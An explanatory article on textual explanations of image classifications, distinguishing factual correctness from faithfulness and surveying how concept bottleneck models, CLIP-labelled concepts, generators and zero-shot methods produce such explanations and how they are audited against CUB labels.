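# Textual Explanations of Image Classifications: How Often They Are Correct and How to Audit Them

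## What the explanations claim and how they can be wrong

A textual explanation of an image classification is a short text that gives reasons for a computer program's answer about a picture. The program, called an image classifier, assigns a photograph to one class from a fixed set, such as 200 bird species or a few dozen kinds of landscape. An explanation adds a reason to the class name and perhaps percentage that the user would otherwise get, as in "a brambling, because of the orange mottled plumage". Developers use these texts to find out whether a classifier relies on sensible evidence, and doctors may see them next to a computer's reading of an X-ray.

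The brambling sentence claims that the bird in the photograph has orange mottled plumage, and that this plumage moved the classifier towards "brambling" and away from other species. Either claim can be false while the other is true, and checking one reveals little about the other.

### How a classifier reaches an answer

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers that record the colour of each point. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026), the source of the brambling example, describes the usual classifier as two functions. The first, f, turns the image x into a list of numbers called features, z = f(x), often several hundred or a few thousand long. The second, g, turns the features into one score for each class, called a logit, and the classifier picks the class with the highest logit. A bird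 classifier might give brambling a logit of 6.1, chaffinch 3.0 and every other species less.

Nobody decides beforehand what the features stand for. During training, an algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal settings until the correct class usually gets the highest logit, and the features end up as whatever numbers help with that. One may rise with orange feathers, another with some blend of snow, beak and shadow that has no name. A concept is a feature that a person can name and look for in an image, such as "striped chest", "curved beak" or "water". A textual explanation has to translate unnamed numbers into named concepts, and many errors arise in that translation.

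One type of classifier, the concept bottleneck model (CBM), has named concepts built into the calculation. It first computes a concept score for every concept on a list, and then computes the logits from those scores, usually as a weighted sum:

logit of class c = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

Here s₁ is the score of the first concept in this image, w₁ is that concept's learned weight for class c, and K is the number of concepts. A concept's contribution to the class is its score times its weight. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) describes explaining such a model as reading off which concepts contributed most.

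### What the reader gets to see

Explanations come as ranked lists or as sentences. In a user study, *CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, 2026) showed participants the five concepts that contributed most to the predicted class, with contributions rescaled to add up to one, and dropped any that then fell below 0.01. Some lists have odd entries. One in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026), compiled for the American goldfinch class as a whole, starts with "a yellow throat and breast", but its third entry is "a red crest on the head", which no American goldfinch has, and its seventh is "chili peppers". Some lists also include absences, because a low score for a concept can count in favour of a class. *VLG-CBM* (2024) reproduces bird explanations with entries such as "NOT dark wingtips (2.07)", where the number is the contribution.

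*Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification* (Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek, 2024) presents explanations written as sentences. One reads "The model classified this image as 'lakeside' because it detected water", then mentions mountains in the upper half of the picture and walkways at the bottom. The word "because" makes this a claim about the classifier, as the ranking does in a list. Without the "because" or the ranking, the text would only describe the image, as a caption does.

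### One photograph, four stated concepts

Suppose a photograph shows a brambling, a northern finch, standing on snow in winter and facing the camera. It has an orange breast and a yellow bill, and seeds lie around its feet. Bramblings also have a white rump, which helps birdwatchers tell them from chaffinches, but in this picture the body hides it. The classifier outputs the logits above, 6.1 for brambling and 3.0 for chaffinch, and the explanation reads: "A brambling, because of the orange breast, the seeds on the ground, the white rump and the black bill."

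Suppose also that we can cancel each concept's effect on the brambling logit without changing anything else. No one can do this so neatly with a real classifier, but in this example it determines the right answers.

| Stated concept | Visible in the photograph? | Fall in the brambling logit without it | Factually correct | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| orange breast | yes | 2.7 | yes | yes |
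| seeds on the ground | yes | 0 | yes | no |
| white rump | no | 1.4 | no | yes |
| black bill | no | 0 | no | no |

An explanation is factually correct to the extent that the concepts it names are in the image. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat et al., 2024), in which three radiologists rated explanations of chest X-rays on a seven-point scale, uses a similar definition and distinguishes correctness from faithfulness. An explanation is faithful if the concepts it names influenced the classifier's decision. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes faithfulness as how accurately an explanation "reflects the true reasoning process of the model".

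Citing the seeds is an error that is easy to miss. A person who checks the text against the photograph will see the seeds and accept the explanation, even though they had no effect on the classification. Yamauchi and colleagues found "birdseed" and "feeding on ground" among the explanations that two older methods produced for a brambling, although the phrases fit many birds. The same team's previous paper, *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025), includes a photograph of a cat for which an older method produced "cushions" and the new method produced "whisker spots".

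The black bill is wrong on both counts. Male bramblings have black bills in summer, so the phrase may come from general knowledge of the species, which a language model can add without using the picture. *Generating Visual Explanations* (2016) documented something similar in an early system that wrote bird explanations from an image and a class label. When the researchers supplied the label "painted bunting" with a photograph of a cliff swallow, the text included colours that were not in the image. The image also affected the text, since the colours given for a Baltimore oriole with the same false label were close to the bird's own. The same kind of error is still possible a decade later, because Yamauchi and colleagues take some of their candidate phrases from a language model that gets only the class name.

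The table has no column for plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader, because that depends on the reader. A birdwatcher may well find the white rump the best reason of the four and the seeds the worst. Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the reasons given with it for the program's real ones. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood how the model worked would not need one. Reference explanations written by people also fail as a standard, because they record what a person would have relied on. Wojciechowski and colleagues asked people to rate whether the texts gave insight into the decision, but note that the ratings are opinions and do not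 measure faithfulness.

*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out that an explanation can be convincing and correct but still unfaithful, if the model reached the same conclusion in another way. Faithfulness therefore has to be tested indirectly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that, for language models, such tests rest on different assumptions and might capture different aspects of faithfulness.

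Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Canceling the orange breast lowers the brambling logit to 3.4, still above the chaffinch's 3.0. Canceling the white rump instead lowers it to 4.7. Canceling both lowers it to 2.0, and the answer changes to chaffinch. Either concept was therefore enough to keep the answer as brambling, though the breast contributed about twice as much as the rump. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that strictly faithful explanations will probably never exist, because an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is.

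### Wrong about the picture, right about the computation

The statement about the white rump can be faithful even though it is false. Suppose the classifier is a CBM with a concept score named "white rump", and the snow behind the bird raised this score to 0.7. With a weight of 2.0, the score contributes 1.4. The explanation reports that contribution accurately, but the score does not match the picture.

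*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-driving car with the same problem. The car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. Because training rewards only the right decision and the rule treats the two alike, the software can learn a "red light" signal that also turns on for pedestrians. The car then correctly stops for a pedestrian but gives a red light as the reason. That explanation accurately reports which signal stopped the car, even though there is no red light on the road. If the rule later gains an exception that lets the car proceed in an emergency when no pedestrians are on the street, the mislabelled signal can cause the car to drive forward with a pedestrian in front of it.

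A CBM's explanation can therefore be faithful about how the scores led to the class but misleading about how the pixels led to the scores. The explanation is true if "white rump" is read only as the name of a score, but most readers will take it to mean white feathers and be misled, because the score came from snow.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, treat this as one of two ways a concept model's explanation can fail. Their example is a "curved beak" score that responds to signs of the species elsewhere in the image. A user who inspects the beak and corrects this score is changing what the rest of the model uses as evidence of species, so the effect on the answer no longer reflects the user's judgement about the beak. The second way is for the class to depend on information outside the displayed scores, so that even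 a list of true concepts leaves out part of the reason for the answer.

### Right classes with wrong concepts, and the reverse

A correct class is weak evidence that the concepts are correct, because the model picks the class with the highest total. In the brambling photograph, the false concept "white rump" increased the lead over chaffinch from 1.7 to 3.1. Concept errors that tend to accompany the right class don't harm classification, so training doesn't penalize them unless it also checks the concepts. Debole and colleagues describe a model that wrongly finds a "necktie" and uses it to distinguish male from female celebrities.

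An explanation can cite features that are present in the image and still support the wrong class, because several classes may share those features. A text that misidentifies a bird as a chaffinch because of its white wing bar and short, thick bill may still describe the picture correctly and be faithful to the model's computation. Kayser and colleagues built their X-ray study around cases in which the quality of the explanation did not match the correctness of the AI's advice. In one case the AI correctly identified aspiration (inhaled material in the lungs) but radiologists rated its explanation poorly, while in another it wrongly suggested bleeding into the air sacs and they rated its explanation highly. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation method must explain wrong predictions as well as it explains right ones. A developer looking for a fault most needs a faithful explanation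 of the wrong answer, which may look implausible because the computation went wrong.

### Counting the errors

To check factual correctness, an auditor compares each concept's mark, present or absent, with what is in the image. Each comparison has one of four outcomes. Suppose the list holds 100 concepts, ten of which are visible in the brambling photograph, and the explanation marks its four as present and all others as absent.

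| | In the photograph | Not in the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Marked present | 2 true positives (orange breast, seeds) | 2 false positives (white rump, black bill) |
| Marked absent | 8 false negatives (yellow bill and seven more) | 88 true negatives (red crest, webbed feet and so on) |

With TP, FP, FN and TN for the four counts, the usual measures are:

- accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) = 90/100 = 90%
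- precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 2/4 = 50%
- recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 2/10 = 20%

Accuracy is the share of all judgements that are right. Precision is the share of the concepts marked present that are really there, and recall is the share of the visible concepts that the explanation marks. Half of this explanation is false, yet its accuracy is 90%. A tool that never marked anything would be just as accurate, because it would be right about the 90 absent concepts. Google makes the same point in its teaching material on machine learning, where a model that always answers "no" for a class that appears 1% of the time is 99% accurate but useless. Debole and colleagues consider accuracy unsuitable for rare concepts. Accuracy can also exceed precision in practice, as in *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), where automatic concept labels for pictures of hazelnuts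 have an accuracy of 0.93 but a precision of 0.76. Precision and recall depend on the threshold, the score above which a concept counts as present. Raising it tends to remove false positives and add false negatives.

Readers see only a few of these judgements. They never see the 88 true negatives, and they will not notice the eight omissions unless they check the photograph themselves. The accuracy they experience is the precision of the displayed concepts, meaning the share that are present in the image. In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) measure this directly. They took the concepts with the highest contributions in each image, had GPT-4o, a multimodal model from OpenAI, judge whether each was present, and calculated the share it confirmed.

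Precision over the concepts at the top of the list can differ a good deal from precision over everything a model marks. If a model marks 20 concepts and 15 are in the image, its precision is 75%, but if three of the top five are wrong, the precision of those five is 40%. Ranking by contribution may even favour mistakes, since a concept whose score is wrongly high moves up the list. Entries for absent features, such as "NOT dark wingtips", can instead raise a list's precision without making it more informative. Any bird lacks most of the features one could name, so a list full of absences can be almost entirely true and still describe almost nothing in the picture.

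## How the text is produced

Some explanations describe in words the numbers that the classifier used to compute its answer. Others come from a separate program that writes the text after the classifier has answered. In both cases, a person or a program decides which words go with which numbers.

### Concept bottleneck models with human labels

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) coined the term CBM in *Concept Bottleneck Models* and gave the design its usual form. They needed training images labelled with concepts as well as a class. For birds, they used 11,788 photographs of 200 species, labelled with 112 yes/no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. For knee X-rays, they used ten findings, such as bone spurs, that radiologists had graded. They resized one layer of an ordinary neural network to hold one number per concept and trained the network to make each number match its label.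 A further stage computes the answer from these numbers alone.

In the bird model, that further stage is a weighted sum, so each concept makes its own contribution. In the knee model, it is a small three-layer neural network, in which a concept has no single weight. To find out what bone spurs contributed, a radiologist has to change the bone spur score and see whether the model still predicts severe arthritis.

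How the two stages learn affects what the scores mean. In independent training, the class stage learns from the human concept labels and receives the model's own scores only later, in use. In sequential training, the concept stage learns first and the class stage then learns from its scores, mistakes included. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise

class error + λ × concept error

where λ sets the price of a concept mistake. For the birds, Koh and colleagues chose λ = 0.01. The joint model misclassified 19.9% of the test photographs, compared with 24.0% for independent and 24.3% for sequential training, and 17.5% for an ordinary network without concepts. The joint model does better because it may modify the concepts to improve the classification. The same freedom lets a score called "striped chest" drift towards whatever else separates the species.

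The labels can be wrong too. Because the original bird annotations were noisy, the researchers replaced them with a majority vote per species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings". The brambling that faces the camera would therefore get the label "white rump" even though its body hides the rump, and a model that reproduced this training label would be wrong about the photograph. This problem doesn't arise in the knee data, since each X-ray has its own concept labels.

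Even a correct label indicates only that a concept is present, not which pixels show it, so the network can learn to predict the label from anything that accompanies the concept. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used methods that trace a score back to the image and concluded that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in it. The "curved beak" score that Saralajew and colleagues described in 2026 has the same fault.

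The concept embedding model (CEM) is a variant of the CBM that gives each concept a vector (a list of numbers) instead of a single score. Users still get one score per concept, but *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that this design lets information the concepts do not capture pass through the bottleneck, so the displayed scores may leave out part of what determined the class.

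### Concepts and labels from other models

Labelling thousands of images with a hundred concepts each is expensive, and few applications have such data. Many recent CBMs therefore take their concept list from a language model and their labels from a vision-language model (VLM), a model trained on images and text together. The usual choice is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has an image encoder, E_img, and a text encoder, E_text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding, and training brought the embeddings of images and their captions close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

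cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

It is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

LaBo, the system that Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) describe in *Language in a Bottle*, directly uses CLIP's match between the photograph and a phrase as the concept score. To produce the phrases, GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, wrote 500 sentences about each class. A second language model cut the sentences into short phrases, and a program deleted the class names. A selection rule then picked the same number of phrases for every class, favouring phrases that differ from one another and that match many images of that class but few of any other. Training learns only the weights, which start from GPT-3's association of phrases with classes. A mathematical function keeps them all positive.

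Mistakes can enter LaBo before it processes any images. GPT-3 generated descriptions of birds when prompted about the flower called bird of paradise, and the researchers had to adjust the prompt. The selection rule also measures only how strongly CLIP associates a phrase with a class, so a phrase about a bird's usual surroundings can score as high as one about its plumage.

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) wanted to turn any existing network into a CBM, so in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* they used CLIP only during training. They asked GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising a class, the things most commonly seen around it, and broader categories it belongs to. The second request was meant to elicit context. For the birds, they used only the first request. A program then deleted phrases longer than 30 characters, near-copies of class names or other phrases, and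 phrases that matched no training image well according to CLIP.

Next, the researchers add a layer that turns the network's features into one number per concept. To train it, they compare two columns of numbers for each concept: the layer's outputs q over all the training images, and CLIP's matches p for the same images. They shift and rescale each column to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, cube every entry, and compute the cosine:

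similarity = (q̄³ · p̄³) / (‖q̄³‖ ‖p̄³‖)

Cubing gives most of the weight to the images with the strongest matches, because an entry of 3 becomes 27 while an entry of 1 stays 1. Training raises this similarity for all concepts together, and the team then drops any concept whose similarity stays below 0.45 on held-out images. The approach builds on *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which uses CLIP to label the neurons of existing networks. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses the cubed measure to train its concept scores.

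CLIP thus determines what each concept means. If CLIP gives photographs of snow a high score for "white rump", the new layer learns to do the same, and no human label corrects the error.

The last layer keeps only 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class so that the explanation stays short. The team rescales each score to average zero over the training images, so a score of zero means "about as much as usual", not "absent". One explanation for a red-headed woodpecker includes "a red head" and "NOT a rosy breast". The second entry means that the rosy breast scored below average, but most readers will take it to mean that the bird has none.

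Oikarinen and colleagues sorted their model's misclassifications by cause. Some images had a wrong or ambiguous class label. In other cases the concept list lacked the concept that mattered, for example when two snakes differ in a pattern that is hard to put into words. Sometimes a concept score was wrong. For example, the model classified a kitchen strainer as a poke bonnet, a type of hat, but classified it as a strainer once the researchers changed the score for "a hat" from 2.70 to zero. Sometimes all the scores looked right but the weights were wrong.

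Classification accuracy does not measure the quality of the concept list. The team used filters to remove phrases it considered unfit for an explanation. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, switching off all the filters increased the number of concepts from 142 to 177 and accuracy from 86.26% to 86.56%.

Similarity scores like these have no fixed threshold above which a concept counts as present. *VLG-CBM* replaces them with yes/no labels from Grounding DINO, a detector that searches an image for what a text describes and draws a box around each match. A concept is labelled 1 for a training image if the detector draws at least one box above a chosen confidence, and 0 otherwise. The method drops concepts that never get a box in any image, which removes non-visual entries such as "loud music" that the label-free method had kept. Some training images are cropped to a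 single box and labelled only with the concept inside it, to train the network to recognize the feature without its usual surroundings.

These labels can miss concepts because the detector searches each image only for the concepts listed under its class. Suppose that "seeds on the ground" is listed for bramblings but not for chaffinches. A chaffinch photographed among seeds then gets the label "absent" for that concept. A network that learns from such labels can reduce its errors by recognising the species instead of the seeds, which is the fault that separate concept scores should prevent. Debole and colleagues also describe a simpler method, in which a multimodal model such as LLaVA answers yes or no for each concept. They found that VLM labels can differ markedly from experts' labels.

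### Generators trained on human sentences

A classifier can also leave the explaining to a language model that has learned from sentences people wrote. *Generating Visual Explanations*, the 2016 bird system, passes the image features and the predicted species to a network that writes one word at a time. Training has two goals. One is to reproduce the sentences people wrote about each photograph. The other is to write sentences from which a second program, a sentence classifier, can recover the species C:

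loss = relevance loss − λ × expected value of p(C | sentence)

The reward p(C | sentence) depends only on the sentence, so mentioning a species' typical red eye is rewarded even when the photograph does not show the eye. Only the relevance loss discourages this. The sentence classifier also identified the right species for just 22% of new human-written sentences, perhaps because descriptions such as "a white bird with grey wings" fit many birds.

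The people who wrote the training sentences, five per photograph, were asked to describe birds, not to explain a classification. The researchers knew this and did not aim for faithfulness. They distinguish "introspection", which explains how a model reached its output, from "justification", which explains why the evidence is compatible with the output, and they chose justification because they considered it more useful to non-experts. *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018), their follow-up, splits each sentence into phrases and uses another model to check whether each phrase matches the image. This check addresses factual correctness, so the seeds under the brambling would still pass.

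In most systems of this kind, a classifier gives an answer and a separate language model then writes a reason for it. Sammani, Mukherjee and Deligiannis (2022) objected in *NLX-GPT* that this disconnects the reason from the process that led to the answer, so they merged the two steps. Their system feeds image features from CLIP to a small version of GPT-2, which writes the answer and the reason as one text. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) gives the format of this text as "the answer is <answer> because <explanation>".

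Sharing a network ties the answer and the reason more closely together, but it does not make the reason faithful. The model writes from left to right, so it completes the answer before it starts the reason, and training compares both with human text without testing what led to the answer. Two of the three researchers, Sammani and Deligiannis, later took a harsher view of the whole approach, writing in *Zero-Shot Natural Language Explanations* (2025) that generators trained on annotated explanations reflect what the annotators want instead of the model's reasoning.

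When such training data are too expensive to commission, researchers can extract them from existing text. Kayser, Emde and colleagues (2022) did this for chest X-rays in *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathologies in Natural Language*, extracting 38,003 explanations from 227,827 radiology reports. They looked for sentences with phrases such as "compatible with" or "worrisome for", used an automatic labeller to find the diseases and findings in each sentence, and applied twelve rules to decide which was the evidence and which the diagnosis. For instance, if a sentence mentions consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) and pneumonia, the consolidation counts as evidence for the pneumonia. One of the researchers checked 100 of the extracted explanations and judged 92 correct.

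Some extracted sentences compare the X-ray with an earlier one, so a generator trained on them can learn to report changes that a single image cannot show. *WeNLEX* (Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira, 2026) also reports that about 77% of the explanations cite a lung opacity, a cloudy area on the image. A generator that always cites an opacity will therefore often match the reference evidence.

Wrong diagnoses are even harder to explain. During training, the 2022 generator received the true diagnosis and the radiologist's reason for it, but in use it receives the classifier's prediction. For a false diagnosis, it therefore produces the kind of sentence a radiologist would write if the disease were present, which reveals little about why the classifier was wrong. Rio-Torto and colleagues add that human-written training data cannot fix this, because each classifier makes different mistakes and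 would need its own set of explanations.

Their alternative uses the classifier to train the generator. For each predicted diagnosis, the generator writes a sentence, a text-to-image model turns the sentence into an artificial X-ray, and the classifier processes that image. Training brings the classifier's features for the artificial images closer to its features for the real X-ray. It also brings the classifier's diagnosis for each artificial image closer to its original prediction, even if that prediction was wrong. A separate training goal keeps the sentences close to a small set of clinicians' explanations, as few as five per diagnosis.

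The weak point is that the method relies on an artificial image. The text-to-image model may add details that are not in the sentence, and the classifier may respond to those. When an X-ray has several diagnoses, the method also cannot tell which evidence led to which diagnosis, so during training every diagnosis in an image gets the same evidence labels.

### Naming the neurons that mattered

Wojciechowski and colleagues start from the classifier's own calculation and bring in words as late as possible. Their method works on convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier in which each neuron, or filter, searches the whole image for one pattern. It takes four steps:

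1. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts at the score of the predicted class and passes it back through the network, giving each neuron a share according to its part in producing that score. The method keeps the ten neurons with the largest shares.
2. A program called MILAN describes each of these neurons. It collects the training images that activate the neuron most and writes a short phrase for what they have in common, such as "gushes of water".
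3. The method lays a grid of three by three cells over the image and notes the cells in which the neuron's activation exceeds half of its maximum.
4. GPT-4 turns the phrases and positions into a readable paragraph, with instructions to summarise and to put readability first.

The neurons in such an explanation took part in the classification, and in the researchers' experiments, switching off the ones that readers picked out from the texts often changed the answer. The phrases describing the neurons are less reliable, because MILAN bases each phrase on the images that activate the neuron most, and the method then uses that phrase for every other image. For example, the explanation for the lakeside photograph mentions "volcanoes and mountains". A neuron that responds most to volcanoes may respond more weakly to any hill, and the text would still mention volcanoes. Other phrases, such as "items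 with straight features" in the same explanation, are too vague to check.

The last step, in which GPT-4 writes the paragraph, also introduces errors. Five crowdworkers compared the paragraphs with the data GPT-4 received. They found invented information in 8% of the texts, omissions in 44%, and correct positions in 82%. GPT-4 was told to summarise, so some omissions are intended, but an auditor who reads only the paragraph cannot tell which influential neurons are missing. Invented details and omissions were significantly more common with Llama 3 70B, an openly available model.

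### Zero-shot explanations of an existing classifier

The owners of many classifiers already in use have neither concept labels nor example explanations. A zero-shot explanation is made without retraining the classifier or learning from human-written explanations.

*TExplain* (Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2023), an early system, came close to this. It left the classifier and a language model unchanged and trained a translator between them on 14 million captioned images. For each image, the language model writes 1,000 sentences from the translated features, and the explanation is the words that occur most often. This reduces the effect of made-up details that appear in only a few sentences. But the translator learned to recover captions, so the words show what the features contain, much of which the classifier may not use when it computes the class.

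Text-To-Concept dispenses with the language model and needs only a simple map. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, pass the same training images through the classifier and through CLIP's image encoder. They then look for the matrix W and the vector b that best turn the classifier's features f(x) into CLIP's embedding of the same image:

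minimise over W and b: (1/N) Σ ‖W f(x) + b − E_img(x)‖²

The sum runs over the N training images, and the squared distance makes this an ordinary least-squares problem. A map of this form, h(z) = Wz + b, is called affine. The researchers use only affine maps because a more flexible map could change what the features mean instead of just translating them.

Once the map exists, the classifier's features can be compared with any text t:

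score(x, t) = cos(h(f(x)), E_text(t))

In practice, the method inserts the text into several templates, such as "a photo of …", and averages the resulting embeddings. Adding new concepts requires no further training.

The main weakness is that the scores don't depend on g, the part of the classifier that turns features into logits. In a made-up example with two numbers per embedding (real ones have hundreds), the map turns the brambling photograph into (3, 4). The text "seeds on the ground" has the embedding (4, 3) and "orange breast" has (0, 5). The scores are 24/25 = 0.96 for the seeds and 20/25 = 0.80 for the breast, so the explanation cites the seeds. The seeds would come first even if g gave them no weight. An explanation could cite "cushions" for a cat for the same reason.

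CLIP adds a distortion because its image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the shared space. An image and a text that match perfectly in meaning can still be some distance apart. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026), which still uses linear maps to CLIP and back, calls this a "modality gap". The gap affects the score because the least-squares fit uses only image embeddings, while the score compares the result with text embeddings.

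Sammani and Deligiannis run the translation in the opposite direction, from text into the classifier. In most classifiers, the logit of a class is the product of the image features and a list of weights for that class, so the weights for "tench" mark the direction in feature space that counts as tench, a freshwater fish. The researchers train a small network to predict these weights w_c from the text "an image of a tench", and likewise for every other class, by minimising

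Σ (1 − cos(ŵ_c, w_c))

where ŵ_c is the prediction. The text encoder is one that has never been trained on images, and the training takes about ten seconds. From then on, any sentence has a position in the classifier's own feature space. GPT-2 writes the explanation word by word, and at each word the method steers it towards continuations whose position is close to the features of the image.

In one of their examples, a classifier labelled a photograph of a leatherback turtle as a volcano. The explanation mentions lava flows and "a bright red glow". The photograph shows no lava, but the red glow could well have misled the classifier, and the researchers infer that the classifier is less accurate when colours change.

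The map is also the method's weak point. Most of these classifiers were trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, so the network learns from 1,000 short texts and has to estimate the position of every other sentence. The researchers call the problem ill-posed, meaning that the data do not determine a single right answer. Rio-Torto and colleagues doubt that the training would succeed for a classifier with far fewer classes. The method also writes several explanations and uses CLIP to pick the one that best fits the image. The researchers chose this step to avoid selecting with the same measure that had steered the writing, but it favours the text that best describes the picture.

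TEXTER, the 2025 method of Yamauchi and colleagues, tries to remove the seeds and cushions before it uses any text. It first calculates each neuron's contribution to the class logit with integrated gradients. This method moves the features from all zeros to their actual values in 100 steps, measures at each step how steeply the logit rises with the neuron, and multiplies the average slope by the neuron's value. A neuron with the value 2 and an average slope of 0.5 contributes 1.0 to the logit.

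TEXTER keeps the six neurons that contribute most and generates an artificial picture, called a concept image, that activates them as strongly as possible. It passes this picture through the classifier and the affine map, then compares the result with the embeddings of about 130 candidate texts. A language model that receives only the class name writes 100 of these texts, and a VLM that also receives the photograph writes 30. The texts with the highest cosine similarity become the explanation.

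In transformers, a newer type of network, single neurons mix too many things for this to work. Given concept images made directly from its features, one such classifier returned its original class in only 11% of cases. Yamauchi and colleagues raised this to 99% by first re-expressing the features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each image through a few active units out of many.

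The concept image may still contain elements that played no part in the decision, and the method still relies on CLIP to match the image to texts. If none of the 130 candidate texts describes the feature that mattered, the method returns the nearest wrong ones without indicating that anything is missing. In their 2026 paper, Yamauchi and colleagues also use a candidate list, but they rank the texts by an influence score, which estimates how much the class logit would rise if the features moved slightly towards each text.

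### General multimodal models

A general multimodal model such as GPT-4o can also be shown an image and asked for a class and a reason. The model generates both as text, and nothing built into this process ties the reason to what determined the class. When asked to explain another classifier's answer, the model has only the image and the class name to work from. Yamauchi and colleagues point out that such models are designed for general image understanding, not for explaining a particular classifier.

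| Family | Access needed | Source of the words | Do the stated concepts take part in computing the class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM with human labels | Training images with concept labels; a new or retrained classifier | Concept list written by people | Yes, through their scores |
| CBM labelled by a VLM | Training images with class labels; a VLM, for LaBo also in use | Usually a list from a language model, filtered by programs | Yes, through their scores, whose meaning the VLM sets |
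| Generator trained on human sentences | The classifier's features and prediction; thousands of sentences, or a few per diagnosis in the newest X-ray model | A language model that imitates the sentences | No |
| Neuron pipeline | All activations inside a convolutional network; its training images | MILAN's phrases, rewritten by a language model | The neurons do; the phrases are attached afterwards |
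| Text-To-Concept | The classifier's features; unlabelled images; CLIP | Any list of candidate texts | Not necessarily; the score ignores the logits |
| Text mapped into the classifier (Sammani and Deligiannis) | The classifier's features, class weights and class names | GPT-2, steered towards the image features | Not necessarily; the score measures closeness to the features |
| TEXTER | The classifier's features and gradients; unlabelled images; CLIP | Candidates from a language model and a VLM | The chosen neurons do; the texts are matched to them afterwards |
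| General multimodal model | The image, and the class name if another classifier chose it | The model itself | Unknown for its own answer; no for another classifier's |

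## Comparing predicted concepts with human labels

The simplest way to check the concepts in an explanation is to count how often the model's labels match those people have already given the same photographs. Papers on concept models have reported such scores since 2020, often above 90%. High scores are easier to reach because the usual labels for the most popular dataset describe species instead of individual photographs, and because most concepts are absent from most images.

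### Two sets of labels for the same birds

Koh and colleagues used the Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB) photograph collection for their bird model, and it is still the most common dataset in CBM research. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) counted the datasets in 123 papers on CBMs and found CUB in 72. The next most common, a collection of animal photographs, appeared in 22.

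Each photograph was labelled by one worker on the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. The worker recorded whether each of 312 attributes, such as bill shapes and wing colours, was present, and how certain the judgement was, from 1 (not visible) to 4 (definitely). These judgements, the image-level labels, contain mistakes. For example, Saralajew and colleagues reproduce a photograph that shows only a bird's head, but the worker also described the body and tail. Because each photograph had only one annotator, CUB cannot be used to calculate how often two careful people would disagree.

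Koh and colleagues produced the class-level labels by taking a majority vote within each species, so a brambling is labeled "white rump" even when its body covers the rump. The vote can also remove labels for visible features. A species has about 59 photographs. Suppose the workers marked a black bill in 20 of them, all of males in summer. After the vote, all 59 are labeled "no black bill", including the 20 that show one. The researchers then dropped the attributes that remained in too few species, which left 112 of the 312.

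With voting, one worker's mistake rarely changes the label, as Koh and colleagues intended, but real differences between males and females, between plumages and between poses are also lost. Saralajew and colleagues compared the two sets of labels over all pairs of an image and a concept and found about 82% agreement. Agreement rose to only 84% when they kept just the pairs for which the worker was fully certain, about 55% of the total, so doubtful judgements aren't the main reason for the disagreement. Agreement was lowest for features that are hard to see, such as tails and fine details of shape.

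In about 65% of the disagreements, the worker marked the concept as present and the vote changed it to "absent". In the rest, the species has the feature but the worker did not mark it in that photograph, as with the covered rump.

For an explanation such as "a brambling, because of the white rump", class-level labels can only show whether bramblings usually have a white rump. Factual correctness depends on what is in the image, so checking it requires image-level labels. Most published concept accuracies for CUB use class-level labels, so they mainly measure how well a model has learned what each species typically looks like.

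### Recognising the species is enough

Under class-level labels, all photographs of a species share the same 112 concept labels. A program that recognises the species can score 100% on the concepts by looking up that species' labels, even if it uses the beak and wing only to identify the bird.

The program doesn't even need to be very good at recognising birds. The CEM that Saralajew and colleagues trained on class-level labels gives the right species for 76.9% of the test photographs. Suppose that its mistakes are similar species, which share 80% of their labels with the right one. Looking up the concepts would then give a concept accuracy of

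0.769 × 100% + 0.231 × 80% = 95.4%

This CEM's measured concept accuracy is 94.9%. The close match proves nothing, because the 80% is an assumption, but it does show that a model can easily score 95% without searching for individual features.

A model that marked exactly what the workers marked would agree with the class-level labels on only 82% of pairs. To reach 95%, a model has to mark features that are typical of the species but not visible, and leave out visible features that are not typical. The CEM seems to do this. Its marks differ from the nearest species list in 3.9 of the 112 concepts on average, while the workers' marks differ from the list of the bird's own species in about 20.

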